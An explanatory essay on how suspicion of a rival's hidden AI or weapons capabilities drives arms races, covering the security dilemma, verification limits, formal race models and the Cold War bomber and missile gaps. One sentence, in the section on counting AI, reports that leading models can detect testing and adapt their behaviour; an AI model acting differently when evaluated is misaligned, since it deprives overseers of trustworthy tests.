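# Arms racing driven by secret AI capabilities: suspicion, parallel development and the spread of AI weapons

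## How fear of a rival's hidden weapon can start an arms race

An arms race is a competition in which two or more states build up their weapons in response to one another. Britain and Germany raced to build warships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Armed forces now want artificial intelligence (AI) for drones, cyber operations and military decision-making, but a government often cannot tell how far a rival has got in developing it. If the government thinks the rival may be ahead, it may develop the same capability as a precaution, and the rival may notice and respond by building its own.

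A hidden capability is a weapon, model or skill that a state or company has, or that others think it has, and that outsiders cannot confirm. Drexler's *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* gives the real example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023. A parallel programme is one that a state starts or speeds up to match what a rival has, or what it believes the rival has. Hedging means investing now in protection against a threat that may not exist. Much of the American debate about Chinese AI concerns this kind of uncertain threat. The Axios article *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described the debate as more about "the risk of being surprised tomorrow" than about what Chinese models can do today.

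An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense uses almost the same words in a definition quoted in Sparrow's *Twenty Seconds to Comply*. The United Nations expert group on such weapons, the GGE on LAWS, provisionally settled on similar wording in its *Rolling text* (2025). The UN talks of November 2026 ended with an agreement to hold more talks, according to ABC News in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

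Some scholars define an arms race more strictly. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, uses a test that Michael Wallace proposed in 1979, which requires two or more rivals to increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10%, sometimes reaching 20 or 25%. Scharre concluded that military AI did not meet this test and that "security dilemma" was a better term.

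### The security dilemma and private information

In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so both arm. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts this with safety at home, where a household can put bars on its windows without alarming its neighbours. Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping lanes, but any navy strong enough to do that could also raid another country's coast and cut off its trade, whatever Britain intended.

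Two states can fall into the dilemma even when both would prefer to stay unarmed. Jervis explained this with Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays at his post, and all of them would rather eat stag than rabbit. But a hunter who suspects that another will leave to chase a rabbit does better to chase one himself. Similarly, each state most prefers that neither arms, then that it alone is armed, then that both are armed, and least prefers to be unarmed while the other is armed. Some writers on superintelligence call a contest with these preferences a trust dilemma. Each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and a state that voices its doubts gives the other a reason to doubt it in return.

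*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) helps explain why the two rivals cannot just tell each other the truth. Suppose two states dispute $100, a war would cost each of them $20, and each has an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth $30 to each, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than $30. But if each is sure it would win, fighting looks worth $80 to both, and no division of $100 can give each of them $80. Two rational governments can reach such incompatible estimates if each has private information, meaning relevant facts that the other lacks. They could in principle share it, but both have reasons to mislead. A state may exaggerate its strength to deter attack or win concessions, or conceal its strength because an enemy who knows about a weapon or a plan can prepare for it.

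Fearon uses the example of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence on its rival's forces than Russia did, and it knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own untested army. But it could not use this knowledge to negotiate a better settlement. Russia would not have believed Japan if it had simply claimed to be stronger than Russia thought, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

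Fearon was explaining wars, but the same obstacle hinders states that want to avoid arming. A government will deny having a secret weapon whether it has none or is hiding one, so its denial won't reassure a suspicious rival. Fearon argues that only costly signals are credible, and building weapons is one of those he lists.

### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

Analysts can count ships and ballistic missiles, but as Scharre pointed out, they cannot easily count AI systems. A missile needs a factory and a launcher, and a satellite can photograph both. A trained AI model is a file that its holder can copy onto as many suitable computers as they own. An analyst who learns that a rival has one good targeting model therefore knows very little about how many weapons might be using it next year.

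It is hard to tell from a drone's hardware whether it can attack without human control. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, observes that the same armed drone can attack under the control of a remote human operator or its onboard computer, depending only on its software. Armed forces would regard an inspection of that software as far too intrusive. Even if they allowed one and the inspectors found that the drone needed a human command to fire, the owner could upload a different version soon after they left. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that a violator needs cascades of centrifuges to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons, whereas lethal autonomy might be "just a setting" on a remotely operated drone.

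Doubt can persist even after a weapon has been used in battle. Kallenborn cites a March 2021 UN report alleging that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industries denied that anyone had used the drone this way, but acknowledged that Turkish drones could carry the technology. Wreckage can help resolve such disputes, since the lack of a chip designed for AI is strong evidence that a drone was not autonomous, while the lack of any means of receiving commands is strong evidence that it was. But a government can get this evidence only after the weapon is in use, and it may have decided whether to match the weapon years earlier.

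A developer's public general-purpose AI models may not be its strongest, and Drexler notes that some research is secret, so even experts disagree about present capabilities. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, call existing assessments of AI capability imprecise and "frequently off target". They add that the leading models can often detect testing and sometimes adapt their behaviour, so test results may not reliably predict how a model would behave in use.

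Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre, which outsiders can look for. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, because the cooling equipment is much too large for an ordinary building of that size. In one trial, software for classifying satellite images identified every data centre above 10 megawatts but none below that. Smaller sites are harder to recognise because the cooling for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

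These limits assume that nobody is hiding anything. If a state tries to hide chips, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Tracing chips to their buyers also leaves some unaccounted for. The research group Epoch AI could connect 15.7 million of some 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owned them, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that around a million would remain untraced after further work. They also caution that the 10-megawatt line comes from a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may do better.

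Finding a data centre is only part of assessing a rival's AI capabilities. Satellite images are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from any other, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The number of chips is also only a loose guide to what a developer can do with them. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent considerably less on its R1 model, released in January 2025, than American developers spent on their leading models, and it credited this partly to better algorithms. Someone watching only chips and buildings would have had little reason to expect R1, and senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

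### When a suspicion is enough to build

In this example, which uses made-up numbers, a government must decide whether to build a weapon that its rival may already have. It loses 2 points if it builds the weapon, and 10 if it lacks the weapon when the rival has it. If both have it, each loses another 1, because two armed rivals are in more danger than two unarmed ones. The weapon brings no gain of its own, so the only reason to build it is fear that the rival has it.

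| The government's loss | Rival has the weapon | Rival does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Builds | 3 | 2 |
| Does not build | 10 | 0 |

Let *p* be the government's estimate of the probability that the rival has the weapon. The government expects to lose 10*p* if it does not build and 2 + *p* if it does. Building has the lower expected loss when 2 + *p* is less than 10*p*, which means *p* is greater than 2/9, or about 22%. A careful government can therefore have good reason to build even when it thinks the rival probably does not have the weapon.

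Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival has the weapon, and its intelligence services search and find nothing. How much this should reassure the government depends on how likely the search was to detect a real programme. In 1,000 such cases, the rival would have the weapon in 300 and not in the other 700. A search that detects 90% of real programmes would miss 30 of the 300. If it never raises a false alarm, it would also find nothing in all 700 cases without a weapon. The rival would therefore have the weapon in 30 of the 730 cases where the search found nothing, so suspicion falls to about 4%, which is low enough for the government not to build the weapon itself.

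If the search catches only 30% of real programmes, it misses 210 of the 300. Those 210 are among 910 empty results, so suspicion falls only to about 23%. That is still above the threshold, so the government builds even though its search found nothing. At this threshold, a search has to catch more than a third of real programmes before an empty result changes the decision. Koopmanschap and Barten give no such percentages, but their findings suggest that a search would catch a large, undisguised data centre about 90% of the time, and a container of 100 chips or a software setting on a drone 30% of the time or less.

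The threshold also depends on the stakes, which people dispute as much as the evidence. Jervis recalls the American debate over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country had enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe nearly certain. They were disagreeing about the harm from a rival's lead, which the example sets at 10. If that figure is 4, building is worthwhile only when the suspicion exceeds 67%. If it is 100, a suspicion of just over 2% is enough, so even the good search, which leaves a suspicion of 4%, would not justify holding back. Governments that expect ruin from coming second would need more visibility into a rival's work than anyone has yet offered for AI.

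### How one side's hedge becomes the other's evidence

Now suppose that the rival can respond to what the first government does. It does not have the weapon, it faces the same costs, and it puts the chance that the first government has one at only 10%, so it has no reason to build. Then the first government, acting on its 23% suspicion, starts building as a hedge, and the rival's analysts notice unusual purchases and construction. Say that such signs would appear 60% of the time if there were a weapons programme and 10% of the time if there were not. The rival's suspicion rises from 10% to 40%, well above the threshold for building, and it builds too. Each side now loses 3, but would have lost nothing if neither had built. The first government may later discover the rival's programme and conclude that it was right to suspect one, although its suspicion was false when it acted.

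In this sequence the rival correctly infers that a programme exists, but it may also misread innocent signs. AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud computing service. Secrecy itself can also be taken as a sign. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) predicts that a state's refusal to let a treaty partner place listening devices on the seabed would cause significant suspicion of concealment. A navy might have other reasons to refuse, such as protecting its submarines, but the other side has no way to check.

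A rival's motives are even harder to judge than its construction sites. Drexler writes that what one side considers reasonable hedging "appears to others as aggression". Jervis attributed this misunderstanding to a failure of empathy. Leaders who know that their own arms are defensive tend to assume that the other side knows it too, so they take any objection or response as proof of hostile plans. For example, at a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that founded NATO, Secretary of State Dean Acheson dismissed the idea that a country might feel threatened by the treaty, citing a biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them.

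Jervis thought suspicion was sometimes justified. British leaders in the 1930s, anxious to avoid a needless conflict, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, and their policy helped bring about a war that devastated Europe. For states that would hold back if they trusted each other, Jervis proposed inspection, which eases immediate worries and gives warning of later danger. In the example, this means replacing the 30% search with the 90% one. The calculation leaves out how each side changes its choices as it learns about the other's progress. Formal models of races examine this.

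### Five questions to ask of a case

Showing that fear of a hidden capability led two rivals to build similar weapons requires answers to five questions. Rivals with similar weapons are easy to find, but the similarity alone does not show that fear caused it.

1. What did the rival hide? It may have been a whole weapon, the number of weapons, or only what the software could do.
2. What did the other side believe? The estimates that leaders had at the time matter here, including how sure they were.
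3. What did that side build, and did it begin before or after the suspicion arose?
4. Was the belief right when the government acted on it? A rival's later programme does not answer this, since the hedge may have caused it.
5. What other causes were at work? Wallace's definition already excludes military growth that comes from domestic forces, and *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) distinguishes a truly reciprocal competition from parallel modernisation, in which two states buy the same technology at the same time because it has become available. The causes can also mix. Fear of French work on poison gas spurred Germany's interest in chemical weapons in the First World War, but by Scharre's account it was only part of the reason.

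## Does knowing a rival's progress make a race safer? Results from formal models

Formal models of races only partly support the idea that better information would calm states that arm because they cannot see what a rival has. In some cases, a race becomes more dangerous as rivals learn more about each other. Danger also means different things in different models. It may be the chance that a competitor cuts corners and causes an accident, that a state arms, or that it arms without anyone noticing.

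### Two teams that trade safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first transformative AI, in which a team can finish sooner by skimping on precautions. The model has these quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- µ sets how much capability matters. When µ is large, skill usually decides the race and a team gains little by taking risks.
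- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to all. When the enmity *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

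When two teams compete and neither knows anyone's capability, even its own, both choose the same safety level *s*, and each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *h*, its chance of winning rises by *h*/µ. Winning is worth *es* more than losing, so the team gains *esh*/µ. But its accident risk also rises by *h* in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, an expected loss of *h*/2. The gain equals the loss when *s* = µ/(2*e*).

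Now suppose each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rival's, and both set their safety at the same fraction *a* of their capability. Lowering safety by *h* lets a team beat rivals up to *h*/(1 − *a*) more capable, which adds *h*/((1 − *a*)µ) to its chance of winning. Each extra win is worth *eax*. Lowering safety also reduces the team's expected payoff by *h* times *x*/µ, the chance that it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when *ea* = 1 − *a*, so *a* = 1/(1 + *e*). A strong team can therefore be more careful because it will probably win anyway, while a weak team gives up most of its precautions.

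If both teams' capabilities are public, only the leader's margin, Δ, matters. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the other team must drop its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to that team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team therefore doesn't try to overtake as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*. The leader sets its safety at that level, so a leader with a tiny margin takes almost no precautions.

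Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall probability of disaster. Safety is at most 1. The last formula is a simplified form of the published one.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety | Probability of disaster with two teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(2*e*) | 1 − µ/(2*e*), or 0 once µ reaches 2*e* |
| Own capability | *x*/(1 + *e*) | 1 − 2µ/(3(1 + *e*)) if µ is below 1 + *e*; otherwise (1 + *e*)²/(3µ²) |
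| Both capabilities | Δ/*e* | 1 − µ/(3*e*) if µ is below *e*; otherwise *e*/µ − *e*²/(3µ²) |

Putting numbers into these formulas shows how the ranking changes:

| Enmity | µ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In the paper's analysis, ignorance is always safest, but public information can be safer than private information when enmity and µ are both low, as in the fourth row. The abstract leaves out this qualification and states that information increases the risks.

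With private information, only weak teams take big risks, so the winner is dangerous only if both teams are weak. Doubling µ cuts the chance of that by about three quarters, and the risk at full enmity falls from 33% to 8%. With public information, the danger comes from a close race, and doubling µ only roughly halves the chance of one. Extra teams always add danger when information is absent or public, but they reduce it when information is private and µ is high, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

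These results depend largely on two assumptions. The first is that the team with the highest score always wins, so even slightly more speed can decide a close race. The second is that teams can know nothing about their own ability, which makes the no-information case so safe. Armstrong and colleagues defended the second assumption in 2013 on the grounds that AI researchers knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. It fits less well now that developers can compare their models on common tests.

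### When luck can decide the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the certain winner. Two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous military technology, and again each subtracts its safety from its capability to get its performance, *k*. But the better performer only has better odds. The first state's chance of winning is

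exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.5 in performance gives a 62% chance of winning at *m* = 1 and a 95% chance at *m* = 6. As *m* grows without limit, the result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

Decisiveness is low when nobody knows which efforts will succeed. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments could judge much better what extra effort would achieve.

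The model's results on information are as follows:

- Having no information is always at least as safe as having private information. A state that has no idea whether it is ahead cannot tell whether cutting corners would help.
- With no information or private information, risk rises with decisiveness unless it is zero. With public information, the paper proves only that risk is higher at the extreme of a certain winner than at the extreme of pure luck.
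- Public information is riskier than private information when decisiveness and enmity are both high, provided that capabilities also vary widely enough. At lower decisiveness, public information is safer.

In a simulation with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, the switch came at *m* = 6.

In this model, disclosure makes states compete less if they learn the gap is wide, but makes them cut precautions if they learn they are close. The second effect weakens as luck becomes more important, because cutting precautions then improves a state's odds only slightly. Rivals who know they are close therefore restore their precautions quickly. When progress is secret, most of the danger comes from weak states, which change their behaviour much more slowly as the role of luck grows.

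Emery-Xu and colleagues concluded that openness helps in the early stages of a technology or in a novel field, and that privacy is safer near the end of a race or in a well-established field. This advice is hard for a government to follow, since they concede that decisiveness is difficult to quantify. They suggest that states which expect rapid progress probably also believe the race is decisive, and warn that unfounded hype can therefore add to the danger.

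They also extended the model to a race in which the loser tests its technology too. Risk rises as the loser's share of the testing grows, because each state bears less of the harm from its own carelessness and the likely loser tends to be less careful. This version is closer to two parallel programmes than a model in which only the winner can cause an accident.

The paper illustrates its results with four historical cases. Argentina and Brazil knew they were far behind the nuclear powers and did not race. The public launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed a close contest and set off the space race. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking rivals to follow. The fourth case is the American missile build-up that followed Soviet boasts. Some of these cases fit the model poorly. The paper places South Africa close behind a capable leader, although its six weapons left it far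 behind either superpower. In the missile case, American estimates were badly wrong, but states in the model hold correct beliefs about the range of capabilities they might face.

### Why a state may prefer to leave its rivals guessing

In both models, the competitors are already racing and choose only how carefully to do so. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) examines the earlier decision to arm. Two players choose at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. Each player's first choice is almost certainly that neither does, but there is a small chance that a player wants the weapons whatever the other does. Under some conditions, that small chance makes an arms race certain. If the chance is small enough, however, there is also an outcome in which the players talk first and almost always avoid the race, even though what they say isn't binding and lying carries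 no direct penalty.

In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) asked whether inspections would discourage a small power from arming. In their model, the small power faces a big power that already has advanced weapons. The small power decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail, and only it learns the outcome. It can then admit inspectors, who never make mistakes, or refuse them. Finally, the big power decides whether to attack. Its leader may be a dove, who never attacks; a hawk, who attacks even a country thought to be armed; or an opportunist, who attacks only if the target is probably unarmed.

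Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the leader has a 50% chance of being a dove, 30% of being an opportunist and 20% of being a hawk. If everyone can see whether the small power has the weapon, it faces a 50% chance of attack when unarmed and 20% when armed. Having the weapon lowers the risk of attack by 30 percentage points, which is a strong reason to build one. In the equilibrium with full disclosure, the small power always tries to build one.

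Without inspections, an opportunist has to guess whether the small power is armed. Some opportunists attack and others hold back, so the chance of attack is between 20% and 50% either way. A secret weapon no longer prevents an attack and is useful only for fighting one off. If the programme is expensive enough, an ordinary small power will therefore invest only some of the time. Opportunists' uncertainty still deters some attacks when it is unarmed, but only because it is sometimes armed.

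Revealing a successful weapons programme would deter an opportunist, but it could also provoke an attack by the big power. The model includes a small chance that the small power has a "crazy" leader who might share weapons with terrorists, and revealing a weapon could convince the big power that it faces such a leader.

Whether ambiguity helps the big power depends on the cost of the programme:

- At a high cost, the small power would not arm even in full view, so the big power gains nothing from ambiguity. The conventional case for inspections holds.
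- At an intermediate cost, ambiguity reduces arming so much that doves, hawks and opportunists all prefer it.
- At a low cost, the small power will probably arm anyway, and at least some opportunists would rather know the result.

The small power does not always gain from doubt either. Doubt saves it from some attacks when it is unarmed but exposes it to others when it is armed, so whether it gains overall depends on how likely each kind of opponent is. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Saddam Hussein, who told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but refused to remove all doubt because he thought that would embolden his enemies. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003 anyway.

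When the cost is low and hawks are not too common, talk can reveal who needs inspections. Opportunists demand them forcefully, and the small power responds by arming and then showing its weapons. Doves and hawks both use conciliatory language, because neither would base its actions on an inspector's findings and both want the small power to stay unarmed. If hawks are too common relative to doves, this language no longer reassures the small power.

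This is the strongest formal argument that secrecy can restrain arming, but it concerns a weak state hiding from a strong one that might attack. It does not show that two great powers would arm less if each hid its work from the other.

### Hiding a programme against finding one

Perfect inspectors do not exist, and AI may change how much real ones can detect. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, modelled a contest between technologies that help a state build nuclear weapons secretly and technologies that help others find out. Their Relative Advantage Index is the first capability minus the second:

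RAI(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*).

They set *P* at 20 and *D* at 50 for 2025, so the index starts at −30, in the detectors' favour. *P* then climbs along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, because commercial AI and manufacturing tools keep improving. *D* rises in steps, by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7, since governments have tended to upgrade detection after crises. The chance of catching a programme is

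0.1 + 0.9/(1 + exp(0.4 × RAI)),

which never falls below 10%. It is about 89% when the detectors lead by 5 points and about 31% when they trail by 3. A swing of 8 points is thus roughly the difference between the good search and the poor one in the earlier example of suspicion.

Allison and Herzog assumed one secret attempt every 20 years on average and compared three rates of progress. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years. "Better detection" means three larger and mostly earlier upgrades, and sensors that discriminate better. "Opportunism" means that secret attempts become up to four times as frequent once hiding has a large advantage.

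| Doubling time of the hiding technologies | Baseline | Better detection | Opportunism | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

At the fastest pace, better detection alone achieves almost nothing. Allison and Herzog therefore recommend controlling the enabling technologies and reducing states' desire for the bomb. They justify the opportunism partly by arguing that "lagging detection fosters fears of rival proliferation". This argument links poor visibility to parallel programmes, but they assumed the size of the effect rather than deriving it from states' choices.

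They also drew an uncertainty band around the index to reflect doubt about how quickly both sets of technologies will improve. The band widens each year, and by the end of the decade it spans very different futures. They describe the index as a way to structure analysis, not a prediction. The percentages are best read the same way, since they depend on starting values and growth rates chosen for plausibility.

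### Spies, bluffs, mistakes and firms

Neither model of racing teams includes spies, who could turn private information into public information. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat each level of information as given and leave spying and voluntary disclosure to later work. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* uses the model of Armstrong and colleagues to argue that spying would raise the risk by shrinking the leader's margin, spreading knowledge of rival projects and deepening enmity.

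The first of these does not hold in every model. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard's willingness to use a risky technology depends on how hostile and how capable it is. As the espionage essay explains, a bitter rival that is far behind may see recklessness as its only chance, so a theft that narrows the gap could make it more careful. In the essay's judgment, though, the added enmity would outweigh this benefit. Another difficulty, raised in a reader's comment on the essay, is that a leader is supposed to use its margin to work on safety but cannot know it is ahead if secrecy is effective. The cautious assumption is then that the rival is level.

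These models also leave out bluffing. Public information in them is always true, and the small power in the model of strategic ambiguity can stay silent but cannot show inspectors a fake weapon. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) studies signals between AI rivals, but the hidden information there is intent. A state that may gain a decisive advantage from powerful AI wants to convince its rival that it would not use that advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty.

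The models also assume that a competitor knows its own capability either exactly or not at all, so they can't represent leaders who are confident but wrong, as Russia's were in 1904. The two-country model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also leaves out partial uncertainty about who is ahead. The paper's list of limitations cites an earlier result that more uncertainty about the gap makes a moratorium on superintelligence stable in a wider range of cases. That result agrees with the finding that ignorance is safest, but it doesn't cover a government that is certain and wrong.

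Finally, most of these models treat each state as a single player, although private companies build the leading AI systems. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model could be companies, but everyone learns about them either immediately or never. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) makes AI firms the players and lets outsiders observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay, when the firm deploys them. Until then, a rival firm or a foreign government has to judge the firm by its older products.

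## Cold War programmes built on beliefs about hidden weapons

During the Cold War, American and Soviet officials sometimes believed for years in weapons that did not exist. In most formal models of arms races, by contrast, states hold roughly accurate beliefs about what a rival might have. Historians can now use declassified estimates and interviews with former weapons scientists to compare some of the officials' beliefs with what the other side had. They can also examine who benefited at home, since an official may repeat a frightening estimate because it brings in funding.

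### The bomber gap

In the mid-1950s American officials feared that the Soviet Union was building a much larger force of long-range bombers than their own. They had few ways to check. The Soviets showed new aircraft at public parades, but according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, they made sure that these events "often obscured as much as they illuminated". At an air show over Moscow on 13 July 1955, American attachés counted 28 of the new bombers that the United States called Bisons. US Air Force analysts reasoned that the Soviets must have built about twice that many. In 1956 American intelligence agencies jointly forecast that within four or five years the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States. At one point the Air Force expected 600 to 800 Bisons.

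The journalist Fred Kaplan explains how analysts reached such figures in a chapter of a CIA collection, Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. One Moscow factory made all the Bisons. Analysts worked out its floor space from German aerial photographs taken during the Second World War, and attachés nearby watched for extensions and counted aircraft as they took off. The analysts then assumed that the factory ran two shifts, that its workers would speed up with practice as American workers did, and that the Soviets would open a second factory. They also assumed that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy a long list of American targets. By American calculations that would take about 500 bombers, so the production forecast seemed to confirm what analysts already believed about Soviet aims.

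A team of CIA economists under Edward Proctor doubted the forecast after studying the numbers painted on the bombers' tails. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Other markings showed when each aircraft was made, and the dates left too little time for the factory to have built the missing ones. The team concluded that the Soviets were making Bisons in batches of five, while the forecast depended on batches of ten. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. If Proctor's team was right, the Soviets had probably flown every Bison they owned at the 1955 show. Some analysts later wondered whether the same aircraft had flown past twice, but nobody has confirmed this.

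The argument over Soviet bombers ended in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. The agencies dropped their high bomber forecasts and concluded that the Soviets had decided to build missiles instead. Air Force analysts kept the figure of 500 and, according to Kaplan, just changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". Hardly anyone reconsidered whether the Soviets were in a hurry to build such a force.

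### The missile gap

In November 1957 US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if it ran a crash programme. The United States planned to have 24 Atlas ICBMs ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961. Analysts thought that about 100 Soviet missiles could destroy nearly all the bases of Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers. They feared that with that many missiles, the Soviets could attack first without expecting much retaliation.

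Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this fear. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and the CIA accepted the claim as fact in a paper that June. The agencies made their most detailed forecast in February 1960, in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960). The table compares its figures for Soviet ICBM launchers with the numbers analysts established later.

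| Middle of | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

Even the low end of the joint forecast for mid-1961 was 35 times too high. American analysts had tracked the Soviet missile's tests, but they did not know that the Soviets had decided to deploy very few. The missile needed a huge amount of support equipment and used a supercooled fuel that crews could not leave in it for long, so the Soviets were waiting for better designs.

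Early evidence suggested that the Soviet Union did not have a large ICBM force. By the summer of 1958 the CIA had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests. Convair, the company that made the Atlas, estimated that a missile needed at least 20 tests to become reliable. By August 1959 the count had reached 25, below the 30 to 40 that a panel of experts had expected. Analysts reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites in 1960 and could confirm only the test range. They also calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, a workforce that should have been easy to detect.

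None of this settled the matter, because much of the Soviet Union remained unseen. The U-2 spy plane had photographed the missile test centres but not most of the places where the Soviets might have put missiles. Eisenhower also suspended its flights for sixteen months, while the Soviets were protesting about them and some of his officials hoped for arms control. In May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2, and the flights over their territory ended. The Air Force argued that the missiles were in the areas nobody had searched. Some officers at Strategic Air Command claimed that they were hidden in barns and monasteries, which a lack of evidence could hardly disprove.

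In August 1960 the CIA expected 400 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, the Air Force expected 700, and the Army and Navy expected 200, though all of them had access to much the same evidence. British analysts worked from very similar raw intelligence and made more accurate forecasts, so much of the American error came from assumptions.

Better observation corrected the estimates. The first successful Corona spy satellite mission, also in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. In April 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for the United States and Britain, told his contacts that the missile gap was a hoax. The agencies still put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers that June. Over the summer, satellite photographs showed that many suspected sites had no missiles or were only at an early stage of construction.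 On 21 September, almost four years after the forecast of 500, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high.

### What the United States built, and who gained

After the Soviet launches of 1957, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once. It deployed its first ICBM unit in 1959, and Bird and Bird judge that it was ahead of the Soviet Union by 1961 and probably as early as 1959. The Air Force spread its bombers over more bases and planned to keep some in the air. It also developed the Minuteman missile for hardened shelters, while the Navy built Polaris submarines that carried sixteen missiles each. According to Bird and Bird, the September 1961 estimate gave officials their first sound basis in more than seven years for reconsidering what to buy.

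The Air Force had an interest in high estimates, since a large Soviet force justified a large American one and a bigger share of the defence budget. Kaplan notes that it accepted measures against surprise attack that would bring it more aircraft, but resisted underground shelters for its bombers. Officers objected that shelters might cost $10 billion and might not work. Kaplan thinks the real reason was that shelters would have weakened the case for spreading out the bombers and keeping some airborne.

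Convair also stood to gain, since it could sell more missiles if the Soviet programme was large. Thomas Lanphier, an assistant to the company's president, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force who hoped to become US president, took the claim to the head of the CIA and then to Eisenhower. An investigation found nothing to support it, and the investigators suspected that Lanphier's sources had included tests of shorter-range missiles.

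The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, also stood to gain from their low estimates, so other analysts discounted them. Naval intelligence had a poor record as well, because its chief had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb. Yet the Army and Navy figures were the closest to the truth, which shows that analysts could not judge whether an estimate was right by who stood to gain from it.

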